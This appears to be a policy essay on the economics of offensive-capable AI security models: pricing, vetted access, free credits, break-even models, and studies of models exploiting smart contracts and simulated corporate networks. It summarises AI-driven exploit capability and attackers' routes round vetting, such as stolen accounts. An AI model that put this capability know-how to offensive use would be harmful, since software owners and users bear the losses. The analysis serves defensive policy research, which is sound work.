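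Anthropic also sells the results of Mythos without selling access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers can scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and the scans are billed as ordinary token use. They cannot give the model their own instructions, and Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access. In the same announcement, Anthropic set up the $35 million fund for open-source security, starting with a few large pilot grants.

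Google and Microsoft were launch partners in Glasswing, so they used Mythos to check their own software. They also sell it through their cloud services to other participants, who still need Anthropic's approval.

### How deliberate was each choice?

The companies clearly restrict access on purpose. OpenAI says it controls Daybreak through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations, but it does not list price among these controls. In their price lists and the announcements that launched Trusted Access, Daybreak and Glasswing, neither company says it set a high price to deter misuse.

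A high price on these models would be a poor way to deter attackers. Someone who fails the identity check cannot buy GPT-6 Cyber at any price, so the people paying $20 and $100 are mostly defenders OpenAI has approved. An attacker might get in with a false identity or a stolen account, but someone using a stolen account doesn't pay for it. Meanwhile, the models that anyone can buy have become cheaper. In September, OpenAI cut the price of its Sol and Luna models by half or more.

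Prices also haven't tracked how dangerous the models are. Anthropic charged 60% less for Mythos 5 than for Mythos Preview, though Mythos 5 was at least roughly as capable. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Cyber "High" for cybersecurity risk and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the more serious rating, yet the premium over the underlying model fell to two times. The Cyber price rose in dollars, but the underlying model's price rose too. OpenAI had said in August that Daybreak prices would change to match each underlying model.

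The companies give ordinary commercial reasons for their price cuts. OpenAI attributed September's cuts to more efficient ways of running its models and reusing stored text (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). Anthropic presented the June launch as a step toward reaching as many users as possible. It was also short of computing capacity, so it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks until it had more.

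OpenAI has not explained the Red premium. A tuned version of Astra should cost about as much to run as Astra, but OpenAI also has to pay for extra training, vetting and monitoring, and it has few customers to share those costs. Professional testing firms may also be willing to pay more. Forkast reads the premium as a bet on the market value of offensive capability. Any of these explanations is more plausible than deterrence, because the customers are vetted professionals.

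Anthropic said its credits were meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached attackers, and OpenAI says its credits are meant to help organisations that cannot afford large security teams. But credits are also good marketing. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's programme puts its models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking, and that both companies are preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI announced the $1 billion on the day it released Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, presented the plan to 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*. Credits also cost the seller only what it spends running the model, which may be well below the list price.

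A company interested only in future sales would probably not start with small water systems and volunteer programmers. But Glasswing's launch partners include Apple and Microsoft, which could easily have paid. Anthropic chose the partners because so many other people depend on their software, which is a good reason for early access but a weak one for free use. The $4 million in donations looks least like marketing, because the recipients can spend it on people instead of tokens, but it is only 4% of the value of the credits.

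The government terms look most like an ordinary sales offer. The half-price rate covers all kinds of office work as well as security, and OpenAI puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people. OpenAI doesn't say why it left Red out of the discount. It may have been cautious, but the buyers would be verified government teams, so limited capacity or a wish to protect its margin would explain the exclusion just as well.

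OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* listing gives fair and reliable access as the purpose of its rate limits, which are not aimed at defenders in particular. The limit rises from 500,000 to 40 million tokens a minute as a customer spends more, so a small hospital with Red approval would start at the bottom, while a large security firm could get 80 times as much. Anthropic's limits on user numbers look more deliberate. By default, an organisation can have unlimited users in the lowest tier, but only 75 in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. An organisation that uses the programming interface and exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

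## When does a higher price deter attackers more than defenders?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it sets high prices to deter misuse, but a high price could have that effect. Whether it would deter attackers more than defenders depends on what each group expects to gain from running the model and on its other costs.

### The break-even price

Suppose someone is deciding whether to run a model on a target, such as a program or a company's network. They will go ahead if the expected gain is larger than the cost:

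qV > pT + K

Here q is the chance of success and V is what success is worth to that user. p is the price per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and T is the number of tokens used, in millions. K is everything else. For an attacker, K includes time, equipment, the trouble of laundering money and the risk of prison. For a defender, it includes the staff who check the findings and write patches.

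Subtracting K from both sides and dividing by T gives the break-even price:

p* = (qV − K) / T

The table applies this to three users. All the figures are invented. Each run uses 100 million tokens and has a 10% chance of success.

| User | Value of success (V) | Expected gain (qV) | Other costs (K) | Break-even price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company protecting its own system | $30,000 | $3,000 | $500 | $25 |
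| Attacker | $20,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Freelancer looking for rewards | $2,000 | $200 | $100 | $1 |

The company and the attacker both use the model at $5, but only the company uses it at $15. No single price deters the attacker and keeps the freelancer, who stops using the model above $1. A single price can deter attackers alone if their break-even price is lower than the defenders'.

If the other costs, K, exceed qV, the break-even price is negative, and the user would not run the model even if it were free. A clinic with nobody to install patches may be in this position. When tokens are a small part of what is at stake, their price hardly affects the decision. The largest price rise a user can absorb, as a fraction of the current price, is the profit divided by the token bill. An attacker who expects to clear $5,000 from a run that uses $50 of tokens would keep going until the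 price rose about a hundredfold.

Real attackers and defenders have many different break-even prices. Raising the price from $5 to $15 stops only the users whose break-even price lies between the two, so its effect depends on how many attackers and how many defenders are in that range.

### What a flaw is worth to each side

For most software, nobody knows V well enough to do this calculation. Smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move digital money automatically, are an exception. Their code is often public, and a thief who finds a flaw can sometimes take the money directly, so researchers can estimate the flaw's value in dollars.

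Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that lets a language model attack smart contracts in simulation. The model can fetch a contract's code, read its current state and test an exploit on a copy of the blockchain. It gets up to five attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if the exploit makes money. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. At least one model succeeded on 26 of them. The 432 runs cost about $335 in total.

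They then asked what would happen if attackers and defenders both scanned new contracts with the same tool. Their model makes four main assumptions:

- A scan costs $3, whoever runs it.
- One contract in 1,000 has a flaw that someone can exploit. They also tried lower rates.
- Attackers and defenders are equally likely to find a flaw first.
- An attacker takes the full value of the exploit, while a defender reports the flaw and gets a bug bounty, a reward from the software's owner, worth 10% of that value.

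At this rate, finding one flaw takes 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. A rival finds the flaw first half the time, so each successful find costs $6,000, and attackers break even when an exploit is worth that much. Defenders receive a bounty of only a tenth of the exploit's value, so they break even when it is worth $60,000. The general thresholds are 2c/ρ for attackers and 2c/(bρ) for defenders, where c is the cost of a scan, ρ is the share of contracts with a flaw and b is the bounty as a share of the exploit's value.

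The thresholds differ only because of the bounty, since everything else in the model is the same for both sides. If bounties paid the full value, b would be 1 and both thresholds would be $6,000. A higher scan cost raises both thresholds by the same proportion. In the experiments, scans with OpenAI's o3-pro, the strongest model tested, actually averaged $3.59, which would raise the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000.

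The same is true of a price rise, as the table shows.

| Pricing | Attacker's cost per scan | Bounty hunter's cost per scan | Attackers break even at | Bounty hunters break even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original price | $3 | $3 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Price doubled for everyone | $6 | $6 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% discount for defenders | $3 | $1.50 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 90% discount for defenders | $3 | $0.30 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
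| Tenfold price for everyone else | $30 | $3 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Doubling the price for everyone makes attackers give up on exploits worth between $6,000 and $12,000. It also makes bounty hunters give up on those worth between $60,000 and $120,000, which attackers still find worthwhile. A flaw in the higher range puts ten times as much money at risk, and the hunters were beating attackers to about half of those flaws. So each flaw the hunters abandon increases theft by about five times as much as each flaw the attackers abandon reduces it. The price rise would reduce total theft only if there were more than five times as many flaws in the lower range as in the higher one. That is possible, because small contracts are more common than large ones, but a company setting a price per token would have to guess the ratio.

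Only charging defenders less than attackers closes the gap, and the difference has to be large. With bounties at 10% of an exploit's value, defenders need a 90% discount. At the half price OpenAI offered governments in September, bounty hunters would still need exploits five times as valuable as attackers would to break even. Gervais and Zhou similarly conclude that either bounties must approach the exploit's full value or defensive costs must fall by a factor of ten.

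Even a 90% discount on tokens may be too small, because it doesn't reduce other costs. Gervais and Zhou leave out the cost of having people check the results. If checking costs bounty hunters an average of 30 cents per scan and attackers nothing, hunters need free tokens just to match the attackers' $6,000 threshold.

Fixed costs also weaken the effect of prices on attackers. Gervais and Zhou add $3 of overhead to each scan in a separate calculation of whether continuous scanning is profitable. A run with Gemini Flash, the cheapest model they tested, used about 3 cents of tokens, so doubling its token price would raise the total cost by only about 1%. Gemini Flash solved just 8 of the 36 cases, compared with 23 for o3-pro, but attackers priced out of the best model could still use it to look for easy flaws.

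### Higher bounties instead of cheaper tokens

Raising the bounty lowers the hunter's threshold, just as cutting the price does. If bounties rise from 10% to 20% of an exploit's value, hunters break even at $30,000, the same as with a 50% discount.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) describes an economic model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which higher bounties also hurt attackers. Honest and malicious hackers choose how hard to search for flaws, and the cost rises with the square of their effort. The software's owner pays only the first person to report each flaw. When the bounty for severe flaws goes up, honest hackers search harder and are more often the first to find them, so malicious hackers succeed less often. In the break-even formula, a higher bounty raises V for defenders and lowers q for attackers. A token discount for defenders should similarly lower q for attackers,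 because more defenders would search for flaws.

Discounts and bounties differ mainly in who pays and for what. The AI company pays for a discount on every scan, including the 999 in 1,000 that have nothing to find, while the software's owner pays a bounty only when someone reports a real flaw. For a flaw worth $6,000, the two cost about the same. A 90% discount on 1,000 scans costs $2,700 at list price. Raising the bounty from 10% to 100% costs an extra $5,400 in the half of cases that the hunter wins, or $2,700 on average. For more valuable flaws, the bounty costs more but the discount still costs $2,700, so the discount is the cheaper way to bring hunters in if the AI company is willing to pay for it and can tell who the hunters are.

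### Defenders who protect their own assets

Many defenders are not looking for bounties. A bank that finds and fixes a flaw in its own software avoids the whole loss, so its V is at least as large as a thief's. It can be larger, because the bank also avoids the cost of repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. An owner can also scan software before releasing it, when it is not racing an attacker to find flaws.

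The next table shows the most each party would pay for one scan. It keeps Gervais and Zhou's flaw rate and even odds for attackers, and assumes a flaw is worth $20,000.

| Who is scanning | Value to them | Chance of getting it, per scan | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner who bears the whole loss, before release | $20,000 | 0.1% | $20 |
| Attacker | $20,000 | 0.05% | $10 |
| Owner who bears a quarter of the loss, before release | $5,000 | 0.1% | $5 |
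| Bounty hunter | $2,000 | 0.05% | $1 |

If scans cost $3, everyone except the bounty hunter runs them. At $12, only the owner who bears the whole loss still does. In this case, raising the price for everyone deters attackers and keeps an important defender. But it also drives away the owner who bears only a quarter of the loss. That owner stops at $5, well before the attacker does.

A uniform price rise can therefore work only where defenders have more at stake than attackers. That is probably true of a bank defending its own accounts, but it is often untrue in the software industry. When a flaw in a program leads to a theft, the program's users often bear most of the loss. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may lose nothing, even though companies worth billions rely on their work. These defenders have low break-even prices because other people get the benefit of their work, so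 a price rise would stop them early.

### A profit margin of 6%

Gervais and Zhou assumed a rate at which contracts have flaws. Xiao, Killian and colleagues later searched for previously unknown flaws and recorded the cost. In a research project that Anthropic published, they ran two AI models on 2,849 recently launched contracts in October 2025. They worked only in simulation and took no real money.

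Running OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of the 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The model found two new flaws and wrote exploits worth $3,694 in total, for a profit of $218, or $109 per exploit. The rate of new flaws was 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed.

A price rise of about 6% ($218 divided by $3,476) would have erased this profit. So in this experiment, a small increase would have deterred a thief who had no other costs and knew the outcome in advance.

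The same increase would have made no difference to bounty hunters, because they were already priced out. A bounty of 10% of the value would have earned them $369 for $3,476 of scanning, so they would have needed an 89% discount to break even. This assumes someone would have paid the bounty, but Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk in the first contract. A real attacker found the flaw in the second four days after the model did and took about $1,000.

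A 6% price rise would not have kept attackers away for long. Across four generations of Anthropic's models, the number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by an average of 22% per generation, with a new generation about every two months. Suppose the seller raises the price until the attacker's cost reaches $3,694 and the profit is zero. If the next model needs 22% fewer tokens, the cost falls to $2,881 and the profit rises to $813, almost four times what it was before the price rise. To keep the profit at zero, the seller would have to raise the price by another 28% with every generation. Over just under six months, token use fell by roughly two-thirds, so the price would have had to triple.

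This may overstate the speed, because Xiao and colleagues measured the tokens used in successful exploits, but most of a scan's cost comes from contracts where the model finds nothing. Attackers can also reduce that cost by choosing targets better. The researchers narrowed 9.4 million contracts to 2,849 with simple filters, such as recent trading and at least $1,000 in available funds. Scanning all 9.4 million at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. An attacker who could rule out half of the remaining contracts without missing either flaw would save as much as they would from a 50% price cut.

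Falling market prices also weaken the effect of a price rise. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability falls by 71% a year. The fall comes from new models that offer more capability for the money, since sellers rarely change the prices of existing ones. At that rate, falling prices offset a 6% price rise in about 18 days and a doubling in less than seven months.

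The 6% also depends heavily on when the researchers ran the scan. One of the two flaws was worth about $2,500 in October but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. With June's figure, the two exploits would have brought in about $20,000, and removing the profit would have required a token price almost six times as high.

A higher token price would not deter larger thefts. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading service, by exploiting an error in how its code rounded numbers. Under Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, a prize of that size justifies spending $60,000 on a single scan, which they assumed costs $3. Even if flaws were a hundred times rarer in such contracts, a scan would still be worth $600. A higher price would deter small thefts first, but a few large thefts do most of the damage, as with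 cyberattacks in general. When Xiao and colleagues tested models on contracts that real attackers had recently exploited, two of the 19 that a model exploited accounted for 92% of the money.

Both studies used models from 2025, so their dollar figures are out of date. But the tenfold ratio between attackers and bounty hunters does not depend on the model, as long as both use the same one at the same price.

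### The precedent of e-mail postage

Spam is cheap to send. To discourage it without charging a fee, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should have to solve a moderately hard puzzle before it could use a shared resource such as e-mail. The recipient's computer could check the answer easily. Later systems of this kind became known as proof of work.

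In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor give the example of a puzzle that a computer needs 10 seconds to solve for each message it sends. The computer could then send at most 8,640 messages a day. A person who writes a few messages a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer who sends millions would need many more computers.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, including electricity and an internet connection. Spammers charged advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, so each computer had to send 20,000 messages a day to cover that cost. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would limit the computer to that number, and a harder one would make the spammer lose money.

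But puzzles would also leave fewer spammers, who could then charge more. Some had charged 0.1 cents a message in the past, and advertisers could afford that. If three messages in 100,000 led to a sale, each sale would cost the advertiser $33, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. To stop spam at that price, Laurie and Clayton wanted to limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day, which meant a puzzle that took about 43 seconds to solve.

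A limit of 2,000 messages a day was 33 times the 60 legitimate messages that an average computer sent, not counting mailing lists. But spammers would buy computers that solved the puzzles up to four times as fast as the ones honest people already owned, which reduced the margin to 8 times normal use.

Spammers could also make other people's computers do the work. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million infected machines and therefore paid nothing for computing. Keeping spam to 1% of legitimate e-mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. An honest user sending the average 60 messages a day would then need almost six hours of computing.

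Laurie and Clayton then checked the sending records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. The daily limits would have blocked some legitimate e-mail from 0.6% to 1.6% of them. Many people turn on their computers shortly before writing, so they also converted the limits to hourly ones, which would have blocked some legitimate e-mail from 5% to 13% of customers. They concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message could not stop spammers without unacceptably burdening honest senders.

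A uniform charge per e-mail should have cost spammers far more than anyone else, but it still failed. To keep up the spam volumes of 2004, each of the million infected machines would have had to send 47,000 messages a day, almost 800 times as many as an ordinary computer. By contrast, an attacker and a defender who look for the same flaw with the same model use about the same number of tokens, so both would pay about the same under a charge per token.

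The market effect applies here too, because a price rise that drives out some attackers leaves the others with less competition. In Gervais and Zhou's model, an attacker who no longer has a rival wins every race instead of half of them, so they break even at half the value. That would cancel out a doubling of the price. Stolen accounts are also a close equivalent of infected machines.

### Charging strangers more

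Supporters of proof of work answered that senders did not all have to do the same amount of work. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, a well-known version, objected that the calculation ignored a scheme that requires work only for the first message between two people. Laurie (2004) accepted in a mailing-list reply, *Proof-of-work analysis*, that this might change the numbers but said it would add many complications.

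In *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, Liu (2007) proposed matching the difficulty of a sender's puzzle to the sender's reputation. New senders and known spammers would get a hard puzzle, and senders with a clean record would get an easy one. A newcomer would move to the easy puzzle after sending a few legitimate messages, and one detected spam message would move a sender back to the hard puzzle for a set time. Using Laurie and Clayton's figures, Liu argued that this would work even if spammers' costs were ten or twenty times lower than those of honest senders.

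CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork herself agreed that infected machines had made the original scheme unusable. Liu's version handles them better because an infected machine has to do more computation per email soon after it starts sending spam.

A discount for verified defenders follows the same logic, since it charges people with a proven purpose less than strangers. But Liu's scheme was easier to run than an AI version would be. More than 95% of the e-mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious, so a high price for newcomers fell mostly on spammers. At an AI company, it would fall mostly on honest people, who presumably make up the great majority of new customers. Spam is also easy to recognise once it arrives, whereas an AI company may not learn that it has given an attacker the low price until after the attack, if at all.

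### How buyers respond to prices

Economists have started to measure how much demand for language models depends on price. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. The best data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, which keeps the quality of the model constant. They found a short-run elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a host that charges 1% more sells about 1.1% fewer tokens. Much of this drop comes from customers moving to another host, so Demirer and colleagues expect demand in the whole market to respond considerably less to price. Some of the measured effect may also come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses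 the host for many customers, partly by price.

Zhang and colleagues compared different models and found an elasticity of about −0.7 for the typical one. They acknowledge that they looked for price changes unrelated to a model's quality but found no usable ones. If expensive models are better in ways that benchmarks miss, buyers are more sensitive to price than the estimate suggests. But when they used only changes in the price of the same model over time, the measured effect was about half as large and very uncertain.

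Price sensitivity probably also differs between kinds of work. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that users pay more per token for work in fields such as finance and health than for role-play. The study interprets this as users being willing to pay for accuracy, although it does not try to show cause and effect. Vulnerability research might resemble either kind of work.

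Nobody has measured how sensitive attackers are to price. They hide among ordinary customers, and those using stolen accounts don't pay the list price. The estimates for buyers in general are not a substitute for measuring attackers directly.

For a price rise to help, the ratio of attackers' price sensitivity to defenders' must be greater than the ratio of the harm defenders prevent to the harm attackers cause. Suppose defenders using a model prevent harm worth D and attackers using it cause harm worth A. A 1% price rise reduces the harm prevented by d% and the harm caused by a%. It does more good than damage only if a × A is greater than d × D, which means a/d must be greater than D/A. In the first section's invented example, defenders prevented $100 million of harm and attackers caused $40 million, so attackers would have to be more than 2.5 times as sensitive to price as defenders. If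 defenders had an elasticity of −0.7, attackers would need one more negative than −1.75, where both elasticities measure changes in harm instead of tokens used.

The Balancer theft suggests that the most damaging attackers are far less sensitive to price than that. When defenders are more useful, D is larger relative to A and the condition is harder to meet. A discount for verified defenders doesn't have to meet the condition, because it leaves the attackers' price unchanged as long as the verification works.

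## Do free credits make systems safer?

A free credit is a 100% discount for an approved defender, but it prevents harm only if the defender uses it, the model finds a flaw, people confirm the flaw is real, someone fixes it, and users install the fix. Credits pay directly for finding flaws, which was already the easy step in 2026. Most of the findings that Anthropic made public still needed checking or fixing.

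### Who has used the credits?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how much of its free credit has been used. OpenAI wanted recipients to use its $1 billion within six months of September, and half that time has passed. Its figure of 2,000 approved organisations covers everyone who already had access to Daybreak, so it doesn't measure take-up of the subsidy. Anthropic promised "up to" $100 million and has not published a total since.

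The number of flaws found also leaves open whether the partners used a small part of the credits or all of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* puts the token bill for those events at £13,000 ($17,467), or at most $44 per flaw. Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). At $44 each, finding them would have cost less than $6 million. But that count comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true total to be at least five times higher. Mythos Preview also cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, Anthropic's earlier model. Allowing for both raises the estimate to about $140 million, more than Anthropic had promised.

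More is known about the training that comes with OpenAI's credits, though not about its results. OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides shared defences to thousands of US public bodies. The pilot combines Daybreak access with guided training and hands-on help for a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders. OpenAI has also held meetings for utilities. Participants in the second meeting came from 40 states, and their organisations serve more than half the US population. OpenAI doesn't say how many participants went on to use a model.

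The only concrete account of use concerns the water systems that were attacked earlier in the year. OpenAI reports that teams used its help to review code and settings, develop patches and confirm that the patches worked, all while the water kept running. It does not say how many utilities or flaws were involved.

Defenders may be slow to take up free credits. IAPS points out that they have to build a model into their systems and daily work before it is much use, which takes expertise and a willingness to experiment. Many operators of critical infrastructure have neither. IAPS also estimates that Mythos cost roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so a hospital that builds its security routine around free Mythos access might not be able to afford it when the credits run out.

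Credits should make the most difference for defenders who have the skills but no budget, such as small security nonprofits and some open-source maintainers. They add little for a company like Apple, which would probably have paid for the scans anyway, or for a clinic with nobody to install patches.

### What more tokens buy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best evidence on the effect of a larger token budget. It built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", to test whether a model can carry out a complete attack. The model starts on an ordinary user's machine and has no passwords. It has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally copy an internal database. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

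AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the first success, in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The strongest models kept getting further as they used more tokens, up to the limit, and AISI expected more progress with a larger budget. By July the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, according to NIST.

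Each improvement costs more than the last, however. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular, a company that also tests AI models, gave models unusually large token budgets on shorter security tasks. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

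AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens, but going from 50 million to 100 million would take 50 million extra tokens for the same gain, or 25 times as many per point.

This suggests that sponsors should spread credits over many programs before they pay for deep searches of a few. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget per attempt grows, this cost falls and then rises, because more of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sponsor who wants to find the most flaws per dollar would stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest and move on to another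 program.

A criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can move to another target when new flaws become expensive to find. The operator of a power grid has to protect that particular grid, so it may have to keep paying to find them.

The simulated network is also easier than a real one. AISI's designers deliberately built in a way through it, nobody defends it, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Getting through a network is also a different task from finding unknown flaws. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. A model searching for flaws can often do that, but checking whether a flaw matters to the program's maintainers is much harder.

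### Must defenders outspend attackers?

Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded from AISI's April results that if models keep finding exploits for as long as someone keeps paying, defenders have to spend more tokens looking for exploits in a system than attackers will. He compared this to the proof of work that secures some cryptocurrencies, where success depends on computation instead of cleverness. He expected software teams to add a "hardening" phase after writing and reviewing their code, in which a model attacks the program until the budget runs out.

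Breunig put the cost of one attempt on AISI's network at $12,500, and of all ten at $125,000. He multiplied 100 million tokens by $125 per million, Mythos Preview's price for output. But most of the tokens a model uses when working through a network are input, which cost only $25 per million. Much of that input is text the model has already processed, which costs about a tenth as much. AISI later priced a full run with Opus 4.6 at about $85. In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley (2026) multiplies this by five to allow for Mythos Preview's higher prices and gets a few hundred dollars, which means Breunig's figure was roughly 30 times too high.

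The mistake doesn't invalidate his argument, because attackers pay the lower price too. Breunig had already allowed for falling prices, and argued that how much both sides spend would depend on an exploit's value. But cheaper runs let more people take part, including small-time criminals and small security teams.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, makes a better objection. He argues that enough attempts will eventually solve a proof-of-work puzzle, but a model run repeatedly on the same program eventually stops producing new ideas. After that, only a more intelligent model will find more. His example is a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that appears only when two small errors combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes identified the errors separately but not how they worked together, and he argues that no number of extra attempts would change that.

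Evidence from Firefox partly supports him. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to find 271 in a later version. Some of the difference may come from a larger budget, since neither account gives the number of tokens used. But AISI also found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the simulated attack and then stalled.

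Breunig is right about frontier models, at least up to the budgets AISI tested, and antirez is right about less advanced models. Early access to a better model may help a defender more than a large credit for an older one.

### A fixed flaw stays fixed

Breunig's rule also doesn't account for what happens after a defender finds a flaw. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, includes a model of software attacks in which more investment by both sides helps attackers while budgets are low and defenders once budgets are high. With small budgets, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so the ones attackers find are usually still unfixed. With very large budgets, defenders have already found and fixed nearly every flaw attackers could find.

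In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and the defenders search for them independently. Each side has the same chance, x, of finding any given flaw. The defenders fix every flaw they find, so the attacker can use only those that the attacker finds and the defenders miss. The probability of this is x(1 − x) for each flaw.

| Chance of finding a given flaw (x) | Usable flaws attackers have, on average | Chance that they have at least one |
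|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | About 10% |

Both sides put in equal effort in every row, yet the defenders do far better at the bottom of the table than in the middle. They have to find almost every flaw but, contrary to what Breunig thought, they don't have to outspend the attackers. A rise in x from 50% to 90% barely hinders an attacker who needs only one way in. It still helps defenders if the damage depends on how many flaws are open, as it may when many criminals are each looking for a different one.

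In reality the searches are not independent, because both sides may use similar models that tend to notice the same things. That favours defenders, since the flaws they fix are then the ones attackers were most likely to find. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports weak evidence of this overlap in Anthropic's public list of findings, which marked two as duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks other people found many of them first, although some may be the same finding listed twice. But programmers keep adding code, and with it new flaws, so defenders can never finish finding and fixing them.

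Defenders can also pool their efforts. One fix protects every user of a program from every attacker, whereas rival criminals seldom share what they find. Willison (2026) and Breunig both conclude that open-source software becomes more valuable because its users can share the cost of securing it. If 1,000 companies each put $500 toward scanning a library they all use, they fund $500,000 of scanning. A company that wrote its own replacement would pay for all the scanning itself. Breunig adds that a popular library is also a more valuable target, so attackers will spend more on it.

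When 1,000 companies use the same software library, each would rather let the others pay to have a model check it for flaws. A credit for the library's maintainers avoids this problem because the AI company pays instead. I think this is the strongest case for credits, but it depends on the maintainers being able to deal with what the model finds.

### Confirming what the model finds

Anthropic has used its models to scan open-source software itself, alongside the work of its Glasswing partners. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results, which stood as follows on 2 November:

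| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fixes installed by users | Not published |

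Anthropic hired six firms to reproduce the findings and write reports, and they had reviewed about one in six of the findings. Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process. It has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. Maintainers apply a stricter test. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanning service had sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity ones, and had yet to rule on nine. These reports cover only one project, and the service leaves much of the checking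 to maintainers, so the rejection rate is not typical of findings that have been through review.

Claude's severity ratings are also too high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A volunteer with one evening to review 20 reports can't use Claude's ratings to decide where to start if 18 of the reports are rated critical or high.

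AISI ran into the same problem when it tested its own research platform, as it describes in AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of the platform. They tried three methods:

- **Reading the source code:** a coding agent reviewed the code like a security auditor.
- **Autonomous attack:** a model started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data it should not see.
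- **Guided attack:** a security researcher directed the model and approved each action.

Having the model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. But many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model rated them, were deliberate choices, or were covered by protections elsewhere that the model had missed. The most experienced engineers spent so much time sorting the reports that this method took the most labour of the three.

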